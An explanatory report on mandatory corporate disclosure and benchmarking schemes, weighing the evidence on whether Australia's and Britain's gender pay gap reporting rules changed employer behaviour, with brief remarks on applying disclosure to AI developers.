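# Mandatory standardised disclosure and benchmarking of corporate conduct

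## What these schemes consist of and how they are supposed to work

Mandatory disclosure laws require every company above a certain size to report the same figures about its conduct at fixed intervals, usually once a year. The figures might cover men's and women's pay, workplace injuries, chemical releases or customer complaints. The law generally sets no targets for them. A public body collects the reports and publishes them, ranks the companies, or sends each company a private comparison with its peers. Lawmakers hope that companies will behave better once somebody can see how they compare.

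In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics, Dranove and Jin (2010) trace the American origins of mandatory disclosure to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. They cite the 1934 law requiring public companies to file regular financial statements as another early example. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen such policies in *Full Disclosure* and called them "targeted transparency" to distinguish them from freedom-of-information laws, which open up government files in general. Lawmakers have recently extended the idea to artificial intelligence. A 2024 California law, for instance, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data.

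### One company's reporting year

Under a hypothetical law, every employer with more than 500 staff must report its gender pay gap and a handful of other items. A retailer opens two shops in March, which raises its headcount from 480 to 530, so it now has to report. The regulator's instructions tell employers to use pay data from 30 June. The payroll team takes everyone's hourly pay on that day, finds the median for men (€16.00) and for women (€13.60), and divides the difference by the men's median, which gives a gap of 15%. The team works through the other items in the same way, a director signs the return, and the company files it before the end of the year.

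In February the regulator publishes the figures of all 1,200 reporting employers on its website, where anyone can sort them. The retailer ranks 910th on pay, and a local newspaper notices. A few weeks later the regulator sends the retailer a private report comparing it with 40 unnamed retailers of similar size. Their median gap is 9%, and women hold 48% of their store manager posts, against 31% at this company. The process repeats the next year, with the previous year's figures shown alongside the new ones.

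### The four parts

The scheme in the retailer example has a size threshold, fixed indicators, a public scorecard and a confidential peer benchmark. Real schemes often have only some of these.

The size threshold determines which companies bear the cost of reporting and which appear in the comparison. Fung and colleagues write that the choice is "almost always politically controversial". When Congress made food companies print nutritional labels, it exempted restaurants, where Americans spend about half their food budgets.

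The European Union recently sharply raised the size at which companies must report on sustainability, which covers their environmental and social effects and how they govern themselves. The rules used to apply to listed companies and to any company that met two of three tests: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover, or a balance sheet of €25 million, according to the law firm Eubelius's *Omnibus I package*. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), they now apply only to companies with both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. A manufacturer with 900 staff and €2 billion in sales is therefore no longer covered, and neither is a cleaning contractor with 8,000 staff and €400 million in sales.

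The lawmakers' stated reasons were that the largest companies have the largest effects and can best absorb the cost. They also cited a report on European competitiveness that had called the reporting rules "a major source of regulatory burden". Neither reason concerns whether anyone was using the smaller companies' reports. Companies that had already started reporting for the financial year 2024 but fall outside the new tests are exempt for 2025 and 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. The directive came into force on 18 March 2026, about thirteen months after the European Commission announced its simplification plans. The companies that must still report now have fewer firms to compare themselves with, because many have stopped reporting.

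Fixed indicators make the comparison possible. Suppose the retailer's men earn €20 an hour on average and its women €15, because a few highly paid directors are men. The gap in average pay is 25% and the gap in median pay is 15%, and both figures are correct. A company free to choose would publish the 15%, another might choose a third measure, and readers could not compare the two companies' figures.

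A public scorecard is for people outside the company. It can be a plain table or a grade that readers can understand quickly. Fung and colleagues point out that grades leave out detail and replace the reader's own view of what matters with that of whoever designed the formula.

The confidential benchmark is for managers. It can include details that would be commercially sensitive or misleading in a newspaper, such as who gets promoted to store manager, and managers have less reason to dispute every figure if no outsider will see it. But confidentiality also means that outsiders can't press the company about the results.

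### How a report might change what a company does

The obvious way for disclosure to change conduct is through customers, and restaurants in Los Angeles County are the standard example. Since 1998 they have had to post a letter grade from A to C in the window, based on their latest hygiene inspection. Fung and colleagues report early research in which restaurants with high grades gained revenue, C-graded ones lost it, hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. This is about as strong as the evidence for any scheme gets, but the conditions favour disclosure. Diners see the grade when they choose, a dirty kitchen harms them personally, and public inspectors award the grades. Most corporate conduct lacks these advantages. For example, a retailer's pay gap does not harm its shoppers, and the retailer calculates the figure itself.

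Workers have more at stake than shoppers in how a company behaves, and they can bargain, leave or apply elsewhere, but they have fewer options. American employers have had to give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals since 1983. One study that Fung and colleagues cite found that workers understood only about 60% of the information in the sheets, and that many who did understand it could neither easily change jobs nor persuade managers to use a different chemical.

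Investors, insurers and large buyers can use disclosures to decide what to pay or charge. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want standardised AI disclosures for this reason. Their model is commercial property, where owners fitted new roofs and made other improvements after insurers raised premiums. They concede that the opacity of AI systems makes weaknesses hard for an insurer to assess. This is a large concession, because insurers can't reward safer systems unless they can identify them.

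Journalists and campaign groups mostly interpret the published information for people who would not read it themselves. American banks must publish figures on whom they give mortgages to. Few borrowers look at these figures, but community groups use them to press banks that appear to discriminate, and a second law, the Community Reinvestment Act, gives their complaints weight. This fits the findings of *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a *California Law Review* article that draws on case studies of environmental reporting rules. It found that many of the rules failed to change behaviour, that economic pressure and persuasion did not drive improvement, and that rules working through legal mechanisms showed the most promise. If that holds outside environmental policy, the most important reader of a company's report may be a regulator with other powers over the company.

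Finally, disclosure laws may teach managers about their own company by obliging it to measure things it never measured before. Companies sometimes change their conduct before any outsider has seen a figure. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, note that food companies brought out healthier product lines well before nutritional labels became compulsory. The companies may have learned something about their products, or they may have feared how customers would react to the labels. The timing is consistent with both.

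### The chain of steps

Apart from that last route, a report changes conduct only if a series of steps all succeed. Fung and colleagues describe a cycle in which a law compels companies to produce new information, readers take it into account and act differently, and the companies notice the change and respond. In the retailer's case, job applicants must find the pay figure, understand it, care about it and apply elsewhere. The retailer must then notice the drop in applications, connect it with the figure, and decide that fixing promotions is cheaper than having fewer applicants.

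The process fails if any step fails. For example, if there were five steps and each worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work about a third of the time.

Disclosure can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues distinguish policies that have effects from policies that are effective, using biscuit labels as an example. A nutritional label has no effect if shoppers ignore it. If they switch to biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the label has an effect but does not help reduce heart disease, which was the reason for it. It is effective only if enough of them choose biscuits low in saturated fat.

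Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) argue in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* that the most important condition for success is that information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both readers and companies. Readers have to find the information valuable, get it in a form and at a time that suit how they already decide, and be able to understand it. The same conditions apply to companies and the signals they get back from readers. A carmaker that needs three or four years to design a new model cannot respond quickly to this year's drop in sales, even if it clearly understands the reason.

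Fung and colleagues examined eight American policies closely, and four passed the test on both sides: financial reporting, nutritional labels, mortgage lending figures and restaurant grades. They chose these policies because good studies of them existed, so the results don't show how often disclosure works in general.

A confidential benchmark involves fewer steps than public disclosure because it doesn't need applicants, shoppers or journalists to respond. Its effect depends entirely on whether managers read the comparison and care that their company is behind.

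Disclosure does not suit some problems even when every step works as intended, because companies remain free to perform badly as long as they report it. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it and letting drivers choose, because lead damages children's nervous systems and legislators would not accept that people in some towns would go on breathing more lead than people in others.

### Why companies might not report without a law

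A well-known argument is that no law is needed, because companies with something good to report will report it and everyone else will have to follow. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Suppose five firms have quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own quality, but buyers know only the range and pay a firm what they expect it to be worth. If no firm discloses its quality, buyers expect the average, 3. The best firm can get a higher price by proving that it is a 5, so it does. Buyers then know that the other four firms average 2.5, which gives the firm with quality 4 a reason to disclose too.

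| Firms still silent | What buyers expect of a silent firm | What the best of them gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the worst firm then has no reason to disclose, because buyers already take silence to mean a 1. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may hide any of them but may not misreport them, and the buyer can tell when something is missing. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman holds back is very bad, and the salesman's best reply is to hold back nothing.

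Both of Milgrom's conditions matter. If buyers cannot check claims, every firm can announce that it is a 5, so the announcements are worthless and buyers expect 3 from everybody. If buyers can check claims but do not notice silence, they expect 3 from any firm that has not disclosed. The 4 and the 5 then disclose, but the 1 and the 2 never do, and they get more than they are worth.

Smaller departures from the model also stop the process part-way. If disclosure costs each firm 0.75, the 5, the 4 and the 3 still gain by disclosing, but the 2 would pay 0.75 to gain 0.5, so it stays silent, and so does the 1.

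Or suppose that half of all firms have never measured their quality. A silent firm might now be a bad one or one that doesn't know its quality, and buyers who reason correctly put its expected quality at about 2.6. Firms that know they are a 1 or a 2 can stay silent and pass for firms that don't know. This case is probably the closest to corporate conduct, where many companies have never calculated the relevant figure and have little wish to.

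Dranove and Jin conclude that unravelling often fails to happen in practice. A mandate addresses several of the reasons. It removes the choice to stay silent, makes companies measure what they had not measured before, and sets one formula and one date for all of them, which no single company could impose on its competitors, but it does not ensure that the reports are accurate.

### Figures that outsiders cannot easily check

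The retailer's pay gap comes from payroll records, which the company keeps anyway and an inspector could quickly recalculate. Other reported items are estimates. A factory with no meter on its chimney may work out its emissions from the fuel it burned, and two honest engineers can get different totals. Companies also report judgements and promises, such as a statement that they check their suppliers adequately. An inspector who has all the documents may still disagree with such a statement and be unable to prove it wrong. Medical errors in American hospitals belong in this last group. Fung and colleagues point out that it can take a long investigation and expert opinion to tell an error from a bad outcome that nobody could have prevented.

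For someone with access to the evidence, records are easier to check than estimates, and estimates are easier to check than judgements. Without access, even records cannot be checked. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. Nobody can tell from questioning a finished model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer paid data labellers the amount it reported. The developer has files on the payments but outsiders do not, and Shen and colleagues suggest that data workers or suppliers who know a report is wrong may have to push for a check.

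How well disclosure works depends heavily on whether anyone with access to the reports checks them. American unions have to file financial reports, but for years the Department of Labor reviewed only a small share of them and imposed modest penalties. Many reports were late or incomplete, according to Fung and colleagues.

The European directive that raised the size threshold still requires companies to have an outside reviewer, but only for "limited" assurance, a lighter check than the audit of a company's accounts. To keep costs down, lawmakers dropped the planned move to the stricter "reasonable" standard. They also let companies leave out trade secrets, and the European Union will revise its reporting standards to favour numbers over narrative where possible. Numbers are easier to compare and usually easier to check, but reports may then leave out what is hard to quantify.

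### Too few companies to compare

The other difficulty arises when few firms report. A rank of 910th among 1,200 employers is informative, but with only ten companies, one company's bad year can move the median, and luck is hard to separate from conduct. Suppose ten equally careful companies each have, on average, one serious incident a year, occurring at random. The chance that at least one of them has three or more in a given year is about 57%, and the scorecard will show that company with at least three times the expected number of incidents. A list of a thousand companies would also contain unlucky ones, but an analyst could see how much variation luck alone produces and judge each company against it. Ten companies are too few for that, and too few for a researcher to learn much by comparing them with similar firms outside the scheme. Regulators of regional monopolies, such as England's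 water companies, have the same problem.

Small groups also make it hard to keep figures confidential. The median for the retailer's 40 peers reveals little about any one of them. But if only three companies report, and one of them knows that its own figure is 4 and the average is 6, it can work out that the other two figures add up to 14. If the trade press then mentions one of those figures, the company knows both. Even with ten companies, managers who know the industry can often guess whose an anonymous entry is from its size alone.

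About ten companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what outsiders would like to know about them, such as whether a company tested a model thoroughly enough for dangerous abilities before releasing it, is a matter of judgement, and the evidence is on the company's computers.

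## Australia: gender equality reports with public results and private benchmarks

Thousands of employers report to Australia's gender equality scheme, and the main figure comes from payroll, so the scheme avoids both problems that a group of ten AI developers would pose. It also combines all four parts: a size threshold, fixed indicators, public results for each employer and a private benchmark. If disclosure changes ordinary corporate conduct, the effect should be easier to find here than in most places.

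The Workplace Gender Equality Agency (WGEA), a national government body, runs the scheme under a law that dates from 1986. For most of the period since then, outsiders could learn very little about pay at any one company. From 2013–14, employers that filed on time could download private comparisons with their competitors, according to WGEA's *CABR Technical User Manual*, but the agency could not publish an employer's pay figures without its consent. Legislation from the Australian Government (2023) lifted this restriction. The agency published the first pay gaps for named employers on 27 February 2024, the date given in *WGEA to shortly publish gender pay gaps of individual employers*, an Australian Industry Group notice to member companies.

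### Who reports, and on what

Under the Australian Government's *Workplace Gender Equality Act 2012* (2025), every private employer with 100 or more staff in Australia must report each year. National government bodies of that size must also report, as must universities and other registered higher education providers of any size. State governments are exempt. Once an employer is covered, it stays in the scheme until its headcount falls below 80, so a company with about 100 staff doesn't drop in and out every year.

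Staff of a subsidiary also count towards the parent company's total. If a holding company employs ten people directly and its subsidiary employs 90, the holding company must report, although the subsidiary alone need not. This makes it hard for a group to avoid reporting by splitting its workforce into small companies.

The reporting year for private employers runs from 1 April to 31 March. They have two months after that to file, and the chief executive must sign. The report covers six indicators:

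- the mix of women and men in the workforce
- the mix on the board or other governing body
- equal pay between women and men
- flexible work and support for staff with caring duties
- consultation with staff about gender equality
- sexual harassment and sex discrimination

The minister sets the exact questions under each indicator before the reporting year begins. The answers on workforce, board and pay come from records that every employer keeps. Much of the rest concerns policies and procedures, and an employer can truthfully report having a harassment policy even if nobody follows it.

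### From payroll to a published pay gap

Employers send the agency the gender, pay and occupation of every employee on a date they choose, and the agency calculates their pay gaps, as WGEA's *Publishing employer gender pay gaps* explains. Employers therefore can't choose the formula that makes their gap look smallest, though choosing the date gives them a little room to influence the result.

The agency converts part-time pay to its full-time equivalent and includes the chief executive's pay. Suppose a firm has five men and five women, far fewer people than a real reporting employer would have. The men's full-time equivalent yearly pay, in Australian dollars, is 70,000, 80,000, 100,000, 130,000 and, for the chief executive, 320,000. The women's is 65,000, 75,000, 90,000, 110,000 and 135,000. The woman listed at 90,000 receives 54,000 for a three-day week.

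The men average 140,000 and the women 95,000, so the average gap is 45,000, or 32% of the men's average. The median man earns 100,000 and the median woman 90,000, so the median gap is 10%. Without the chief executive, the men would average 95,000 with a median of 90,000, and both gaps would be zero. One salary matters much less in a company of 200, but the gap can still move when a couple of senior people leave. The agency allows for this by setting a target range of −5% to +5% (a negative gap favours women).

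The agency publishes each employer's average and median gender pay gaps, for both base salary and total pay, which adds bonuses, overtime and pension contributions. It also publishes the share of women and men, and the average pay, in each quarter of the pay scale.

None of these figures measures whether a company pays women and men equally for the same job. In the latest results, Qantas has a gap of 40.1% and Virgin 45.1%, partly because women hold only a small fraction of the best-paid airline jobs, according to an academic's analysis published by the Queensland University of Technology. The figures also leave out the profits that partners in professional firms share, because partners are not employees. A partnership with mostly male partners can therefore look better than a similar company with mostly male directors.

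### What employers and boards see

When an employer files, it gets an Executive Summary of its results, including its pay gap. It must tell staff and shareholders how to see the report, and it has seven days to notify any union with members on its staff. It must also tell staff and unions that they can comment to the employer or the agency. If the employer filed on time, the agency must wait 28 days before publishing the report. The employer can also write a statement explaining its figures and plans, which the agency's website links to next to the employer's pay gap.

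In practice the public waits much longer than 28 days. The results the agency published on 3 March 2026 were for the year that ended in March 2025, so job applicants saw pay data that was about a year old.

Each employer receives a private benchmark report two or three months after filing closes. According to WGEA's *Industry Benchmark Report (IBR)*, it compares the employer's pay gap, workforce mix and other results with those of employers of similar size in the same industry. The chief executive must give this report and the Executive Summary to every board member, and failing to do so without a reasonable excuse is a breach of the Act. An employer whose comparison group has fewer than five members gets no benchmark and has no duty to share one, according to WGEA. Groups can be this small even though the scheme covers thousands of employers, because it divides them by industry and size.

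### Policies and targets for large employers

Employers with 500 or more staff have further duties, which continue until their headcount has stayed below 400 for six months. They make up about a fifth of reporting employers but employ over 70% of the workers covered, according to Deloitte Access Economics' *Evaluation of reforms to the WGE Act* (2026), which the agency commissioned. Subsidiaries' staff do not count towards the parent's headcount for the 500 threshold, so a group with 2,000 people in five companies of 400 would have no employer that reaches it.

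Since April 2024 large employers have needed a policy or strategy on each of the six indicators. Before the reforms one policy was enough. The share with a full set rose from 16% in 2022–23 to 58% in 2024–25, although a change in how companies file makes the two years hard to compare exactly. The other 42% are not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer that misses the standard is in breach only if it has made no improvement by its second report after missing it. Among smaller employers, which have no such duty, the share with a full set rose from 9% to 33%.

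Since 2026 large employers have also had to choose three targets, at least one of them numeric, from the 19 listed in the Australian Government's *Workplace Gender Equality (Gender Equality Targets) Instrument 2025* (2025). An employer that picks the pay gap target decides which of four gaps to reduce and by what percentage, with no minimum. Other targets are actions. The one on support for carers lists five options, including onsite childcare, and an employer meets it by adding any two that it doesn't already have, such as a breastfeeding room and a support network for parents.

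After three years, the agency compares the employer's final report with its report from before the cycle. The first employers to choose targets will reach that point in 2029. An employer passes if it has met each target or improved on the starting figure, so a company that promised to cut its pay gap by 30% complies even if it cuts the gap by 1%.

This is a weak test, because pay gaps change even when employers do nothing. The QUT analysis found that between 2023–24 and 2024–25 the gap narrowed at more than half of employers and widened at about 45%. If three-year changes are similar, most employers that choose the pay gap target will pass without doing anything. Some that made a real effort will fail because, for example, two senior women resigned in the final year, though the Act lets them plead a reasonable excuse.

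Employers also have a reason to set easy targets. A lawyer quoted in the Australian HR Institute's article *Large employers will soon be required to set gender equality targets* warned that they cannot change or abandon a target once they have set it. In a Deloitte survey about six months before the deadline, 30% of employers that had already chosen their targets said that being easy to meet was an important consideration, compared with 22% of those still planning. Only about two dozen of the surveyed employers had already chosen, so the difference could easily be chance.

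### What happens to employers that don't comply

An employer breaches the Act if it files late or not at all, files false information, or makes no progress on a target without a reasonable excuse. A wide pay gap is not a breach, so an airline with a 45% gap complies with the reporting rules if it files an accurate report on time.

The Act contains no fine for failing to report. The agency may instead name the employer on its website or in a newspaper after giving it 28 days to respond, but it does not name every employer that fails to report. Giving false information to the government can be an offence under the Criminal Code. Reports have no routine outside audit, but the agency can demand further information from any employer and may choose employers for these checks at random.

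The heavier threat is that an employer in breach may lose the right to bid for national government contracts and to receive grants. Deloitte considers mandatory reporting the agency's most powerful tool, partly for this reason. The threat has little effect on companies that don't sell to the government.

Some employers told Deloitte's researchers that others would rather break the law than have their pay gap published. If so, they are few, because at least 96% of employers complied in 2024–25. That was up from 89% in 2022–23, although the change in filing rules affects this comparison too.

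### The results published in March 2026

WGEA's press release *Is your workplace equal?* reported results for 10,500 employers with nearly 5.9 million workers. The employer total counts some companies twice. The record of WGEA's *Employer gender pay gaps report 2024–25* (2026) lists 8,500 private workplaces, 126 national government employers and 1,850 corporate groups, which add up to roughly 10,500.

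Half of employers had an average gap in total pay of more than 11.2% in favour of men, down from 12.1% the year before. The share of employers within the ±5% range rose from 21.4% to 22.5%. The agency's chief executive, Mary Wooldridge, said that publication had motivated employers to act after progress had stalled.

The two sets of figures do not cover exactly the same employers. QUT's analysis included only the roughly 7,000 organisations that reported in both years, and their mean gap fell 0.4 points, from 13.1% to 12.7%. The agency used a midpoint rather than a mean, which alone could make the two falls differ, but QUT's smaller fall is a better guide to what happened inside the same companies. Neither figure can show whether gaps would have narrowed as quickly without publication.

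### Deloitte's estimates

Deloitte tried to answer that question with the employers' own reports from 2020–21 to 2024–25. Companies in the same corporate group could file together until 2022–23 but have had to file separately since 2023–24, so Deloitte kept only the 1,982 employers whose reports covered the same single company throughout. These employers are not typical, since about 34% of their reports come from industries where most workers are women, compared with 19% of the reports Deloitte left out.

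Deloitte mainly used an interrupted time series. It extended the trend from the three years before the reforms into the next two, and treated the difference between that projection and what employers reported as the effect of the reforms. The clearest result was for gender pay gap analyses, in which an employer examines its pay data to find out why men earn more. The share of employers that had done one rose from 49% to 53% to 55% before the reforms. On that trend it would have reached 61% by 2024–25, but it reached 67%, 6 percentage points higher.

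Three data points are few for judging a trend. The reforms also came in gradually. Parliament passed the first of them in March 2023, and publication followed 11 months later. WGEA's *Employer gender pay gaps report 2023-24* (2025) describes the 2023–24 figures as reflecting what employers did in anticipation of publication. That isn't a reason to dismiss the 6 points, since disclosure might work partly by prompting employers to prepare for publication, but it leaves only one full year after publication.

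The rise may also have been a one-time increase. The share of employers that had done an analysis within the past year rose from 46% to 58% in 2023–24 and was still 58% in 2024–25. The agency's data also don't show how thorough these analyses were, because employers only report that they did one.

Deloitte found larger increases in some other actions. Its results table shows consultation with staff 28.8 points above trend. A worked example in the same document gives 21, but that looks like an error, because the published coefficients give about 29.

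It found that outcomes did not generally improve faster than before. Across all 1,982 employers, the median gap in total pay after two years was about 0.4 points lower than the old trend implied, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Women's share of the workforce and of board seats did not rise faster than before, and their share of management jobs rose slightly more slowly.

Deloitte also used difference-in-differences, comparing changes at employers with 500 or more staff with those at smaller ones. The larger employers' pay gaps did not shrink faster. Their share of women managers rose by about 0.8 percentage points more, but this result did not appear in every version of the calculation. The method can detect only the effect of the extra duties on large employers, because both groups had their pay gaps published.

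Deloitte attributes the result to the short period of one full year. That is reasonable, because changes in how a company promotes people take several years to affect who its senior managers are. But the result would be the same if employers were analysing their pay gaps but doing little about them.

### Whether the worst quarter improved faster

The most encouraging result was among the employers that started with the widest gaps. Deloitte divided the sample into quarters by each employer's average gap over the three years before the reforms. The table shows the average median gap in total pay for each quarter of employers, with 2021 standing for 2020–21 and so on.

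| Quarter of employers | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest gaps | −3.0% | −2.9% | −2.9% | −2.0% | −0.9% |
| Second | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Third | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.7% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Highest gaps | 26.3% | 26.1% | 25.2% | 23.2% | 21.9% |

Deloitte estimates that the gap among the quarter of employers with the highest gaps was 2.5 points lower in 2025 than its earlier trend implied, equal to about four years of progress at the earlier pace. Deloitte suggests that the employers with the most embarrassing results may have reacted most strongly to having them published.

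The effect of the reforms on pay is hard to isolate. Every employer above the threshold came under the publication rules at the same time, so there is no comparable group of employers outside them. Researchers studying the British pay gap rules could compare covered firms with smaller firms outside the rules. The Australian reforms also coincided with other influences on pay in 2023–25, including the national wage tribunal's reviews of whether jobs done mostly by women are underpaid.

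The other problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose 800 employers all have an underlying gap of 10%, and each year chance moves each one's figure to either 16% or 4%, with equal probability. Over three years, about 100 employers will have three bad years and average 16%, and about 300 will have two bad years and average 12%. The worst quarter by three-year average will be the first 100 plus 100 from the second group, and its average will be 14% in each of those years. In the fourth year its average will fall to 10%, even though no employer has changed anything. The best quarter's average will meanwhile rise from 6% to 10%.

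Real pay gaps are much more stable than coin tosses, but Deloitte's table shows a similar pattern. After 2023, the gap in the highest quarter falls, while the gap in the lowest quarter, which slightly favoured women, rises towards zero. Deloitte interprets this rise as progress towards equality.

Deloitte warns about regression to the mean but takes some reassurance from the gaps closing faster after the reforms than before. That reassurance is mostly unwarranted. Deloitte sorted employers by their average over the three years before the reforms, so chance alone would produce a sudden change in the year the reforms began.

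Some evidence suggests that more than chance was involved. The highest quarter fell by another 1.3 points in 2025, whereas the whole correction would have come in 2024 if luck lasted only one year at a time. But luck can last longer, for example when a highly paid man stays for four years and then retires. The average of the four rows also fell, from 9.9% in 2023 to 9.1% in 2025, and regression to the mean can't lower the average across all employers. That average had already fallen by 0.3 points in the year before the reforms, though, so the pace hardly changed.

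Deloitte could run a better test with its data. It could sort employers by their 2020–21 gap alone and measure how far the gaps in the worst quarter had fallen by 2022–23, before any reform took effect. It could then re-sort employers by their 2022–23 gap and measure the new worst quarter's fall by 2024–25. Regression to the mean would account for a similar amount of both falls, so any extra fall in the later period could be credited to the reforms or to something else that happened at the same time. Without such a test, the claim that publication pushed the worst employers to improve is plausible but poorly supported.

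### What the private benchmark adds

Employers had private benchmarks for about ten years before the public saw any results, which gives some evidence of what a benchmark does by itself. It seems to have done little, mainly because so few employers looked. Only 37% generated the report for 2020–21 and 28% for 2021–22. The share rose to 65% for 2022–23. Those reports became available in November 2023, just as employers became required to give them to their boards, and this duty probably explains most of the increase.

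By March 2026, 70% of employers had generated their 2024–25 benchmark and 95% had generated their Executive Summary. The agency has changed how it counts, so the 70% is not strictly comparable with earlier figures. Some of the other 30% may be exempt because their comparison group is too small. The rest are either late or ignoring the duty. The law requires the chief executive to pass the benchmark on "after receiving" it, so it is unclear what an employer that never generates one must do.

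Directors may not read the report. Some people in Deloitte's focus groups said it had helped them get their board to discuss gender equality, while others said their board put the report on the agenda and moved on.

Even so, 40% of employers in Deloitte's survey said that sharing the reports with the board had made their leaders more aware of gender equality issues, while 30% said the same of the publication of their pay gap. In industries where most workers are men, 48% pointed to the board reports.

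The survey is a weak basis for ranking the two. The agency's chief executive emailed it to employers that had agreed to hear from the agency, and Deloitte used 436 responses. Nearly two-thirds of respondents worked in human resources. Human resources staff take the reports to the board and may value the chance to speak to directors more than the directors value the reports. The question also combined the benchmark with the Executive Summary, which contains no comparison with other employers, so some or all of the 40% may have been reacting to their own company's figures.

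The benchmark is also less secret than it once was, because anyone can now look up an employer's pay gap and its industry's midpoint on the agency's website. The private report compares the employer with others closer to its size and includes results on some other indicators, but its main advantage is probably that somebody has to show it to the directors. A newspaper story might also bring the pay gap to their attention, but most of the 8,500 private employers will never be in one.

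The board duty and publication began within four months of each other, so no employer has had one without the other. Directors may take the benchmark seriously only because they know the pay gap in it will soon be public.

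## Britain: pay gap reporting and its measured effects

Britain began publishing employers' pay gaps six years before Australia. Its scheme is also easier to evaluate because an official survey records pay at companies of all sizes, including those too small to be required to report.

### The rule

Regulations passed in February 2017 require every employer in Great Britain with at least 250 staff to publish pay gap figures each year, on its own website and a government one. Private companies base the figures on their pay data for 5 April and have until 4 April of the next year to publish them, according to Mondaq's *New Government Guidance On Equality Actions Plans Published*. The first deadline fell in April 2018.

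The six figures are the average and median gaps in hourly pay, the average and median gaps in bonuses, the shares of men and women who receive a bonus, and the mix of men and women in each quarter of the pay scale. Employers calculate the figures themselves, whereas in Australia the agency does. Each company in a group reports separately.

The fullest evaluation is *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* by Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2025. They count about 10,500 reporting employers, which are only 0.4% of British firms but employ 40% of the workforce. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can seek court orders and unlimited fines against employers that don't publish their pay gaps, but it can't punish an employer for having a wide gap.

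In a government survey of 855 firms with at least 150 staff, conducted before reporting became mandatory, only a third had ever calculated their pay gap and 3% had published it. Almost no firms with small gaps disclosed them, although the unravelling argument predicts that they would do so to gain an advantage. Even now, fewer than 600 employers below the reporting threshold publish voluntarily each year.

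### Comparing firms on either side of 250

A firm with 260 staff has to report and a firm with 240 doesn't, but the two are probably much alike otherwise. Researchers can therefore use pay at the smaller firm to estimate what pay at the larger one would have been without the rule.

Suppose over several years pay rises by 10% for men and women at firms just below the threshold, while at firms just above it women's pay rises by 10% and men's by 7%. Women have gained 3 points on men at the larger firms and none at the smaller ones, so the researchers attribute the 3 points to the rule. This method is difference-in-differences with an added comparison between men and women.

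The method can go wrong if employers choose which side of the 250-employee threshold to be on. An employer with an embarrassing pay gap might stop hiring at 249. Blundell and colleagues therefore grouped firms by their size in 2015, before the government announced the threshold, so a firm that later shrank to avoid reporting still counts as covered. About 69% of the firms stayed on the same side. Because some "covered" firms did not have to report and some of the others did, the estimated effect is probably too small.

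Another law uses the same threshold, but it shouldn't affect the change in pay after 2018. Staff at British firms with 250 or more employees have had a right to request time off for training since 2010, so that right was in force throughout the period.

### A narrower gap through slower pay growth for men

The pay data come from the Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings, a compulsory survey of employers that covers 1% of employees. Blundell and colleagues used data from 2013 to 2021 on workers at firms with 200 to 300 staff, about 13,000 men and 12,000 women at roughly 6,000 firms. That is about two men and two women per firm, too few to calculate any single firm's pay gap, so they compared each worker's pay with the same person's pay at the same firm before the rule.

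Before 2018, men at the covered firms earned £15.94 an hour on average and women £13.36, a gap of £2.58, or 16%. Afterwards, men's pay at those firms grew 2.9% less than at the smaller firms, while women's pay grew at about the same rate in both groups. The gap narrowed by 3 percentage points, or 19% of its original size, which is about 50p an hour.

The men's basic pay rose more slowly, but they did not take pay cuts. They also seem to have received fewer promotions in 2019, although the effect on promotions over the whole period is too small to distinguish from zero.

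The 19% estimate is imprecise. Given its standard error, the true narrowing could be between about 0.5 and 5.5 percentage points. *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements* (Blundell, 2021), an earlier solo paper by one of the team, made a similar comparison and estimated a narrowing of 1.6 points.

The researchers also tested false thresholds, such as 150 or 400 staff, and found no significant effect at any of them. This makes it unlikely that a general difference between larger and smaller firms explains the result. The narrowing of the pay gap loses statistical significance in some versions of the analysis, such as when they include all firms within 100 staff of the real threshold, but the slowdown in men's pay remains significant in those versions.

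A more important limit is that the main estimate follows only people who stayed in their jobs. When Blundell and colleagues included people who joined or left, the estimated slowdown in men's pay shrank to 1.2% and the estimated narrowing of the gap shrank to 2.1 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. So there is good evidence that the rule changed the pay rises employers gave, but much weaker evidence that it changed the gap across a firm's whole workforce, which is the gap firms have to publish.

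### Whether public scrutiny made the difference

Blundell and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that publicity was responsible, and call both suggestive. The polling company YouGov ranked 1,342 brands in 2018 and 2019 by how favourably women saw them and by whether workers would be proud to work for them. Companies whose published gap was 13 points wider, a typical difference between firms, ranked nine places lower with women and ten places lower with workers, a small penalty among 1,342 brands. YouGov began the rankings only in 2018, so nobody can check whether these companies were already unpopular.

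The researchers also split the firms by how much they had spent on advertising relative to sales before the rule, since companies that advertise heavily presumably care more about their public image. The gap narrowed by 5.2 points, about a third of its original size, at the heavier advertisers and did not narrow at the others. If both groups had responded identically, a difference that large would still appear by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

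In a survey in Blundell's earlier paper, over half of women accepted a hypothetical salary 2.5% lower to avoid an employer with a high pay gap. They gave up no real pay, though, and job applicants can only act on the figures if they look them up.

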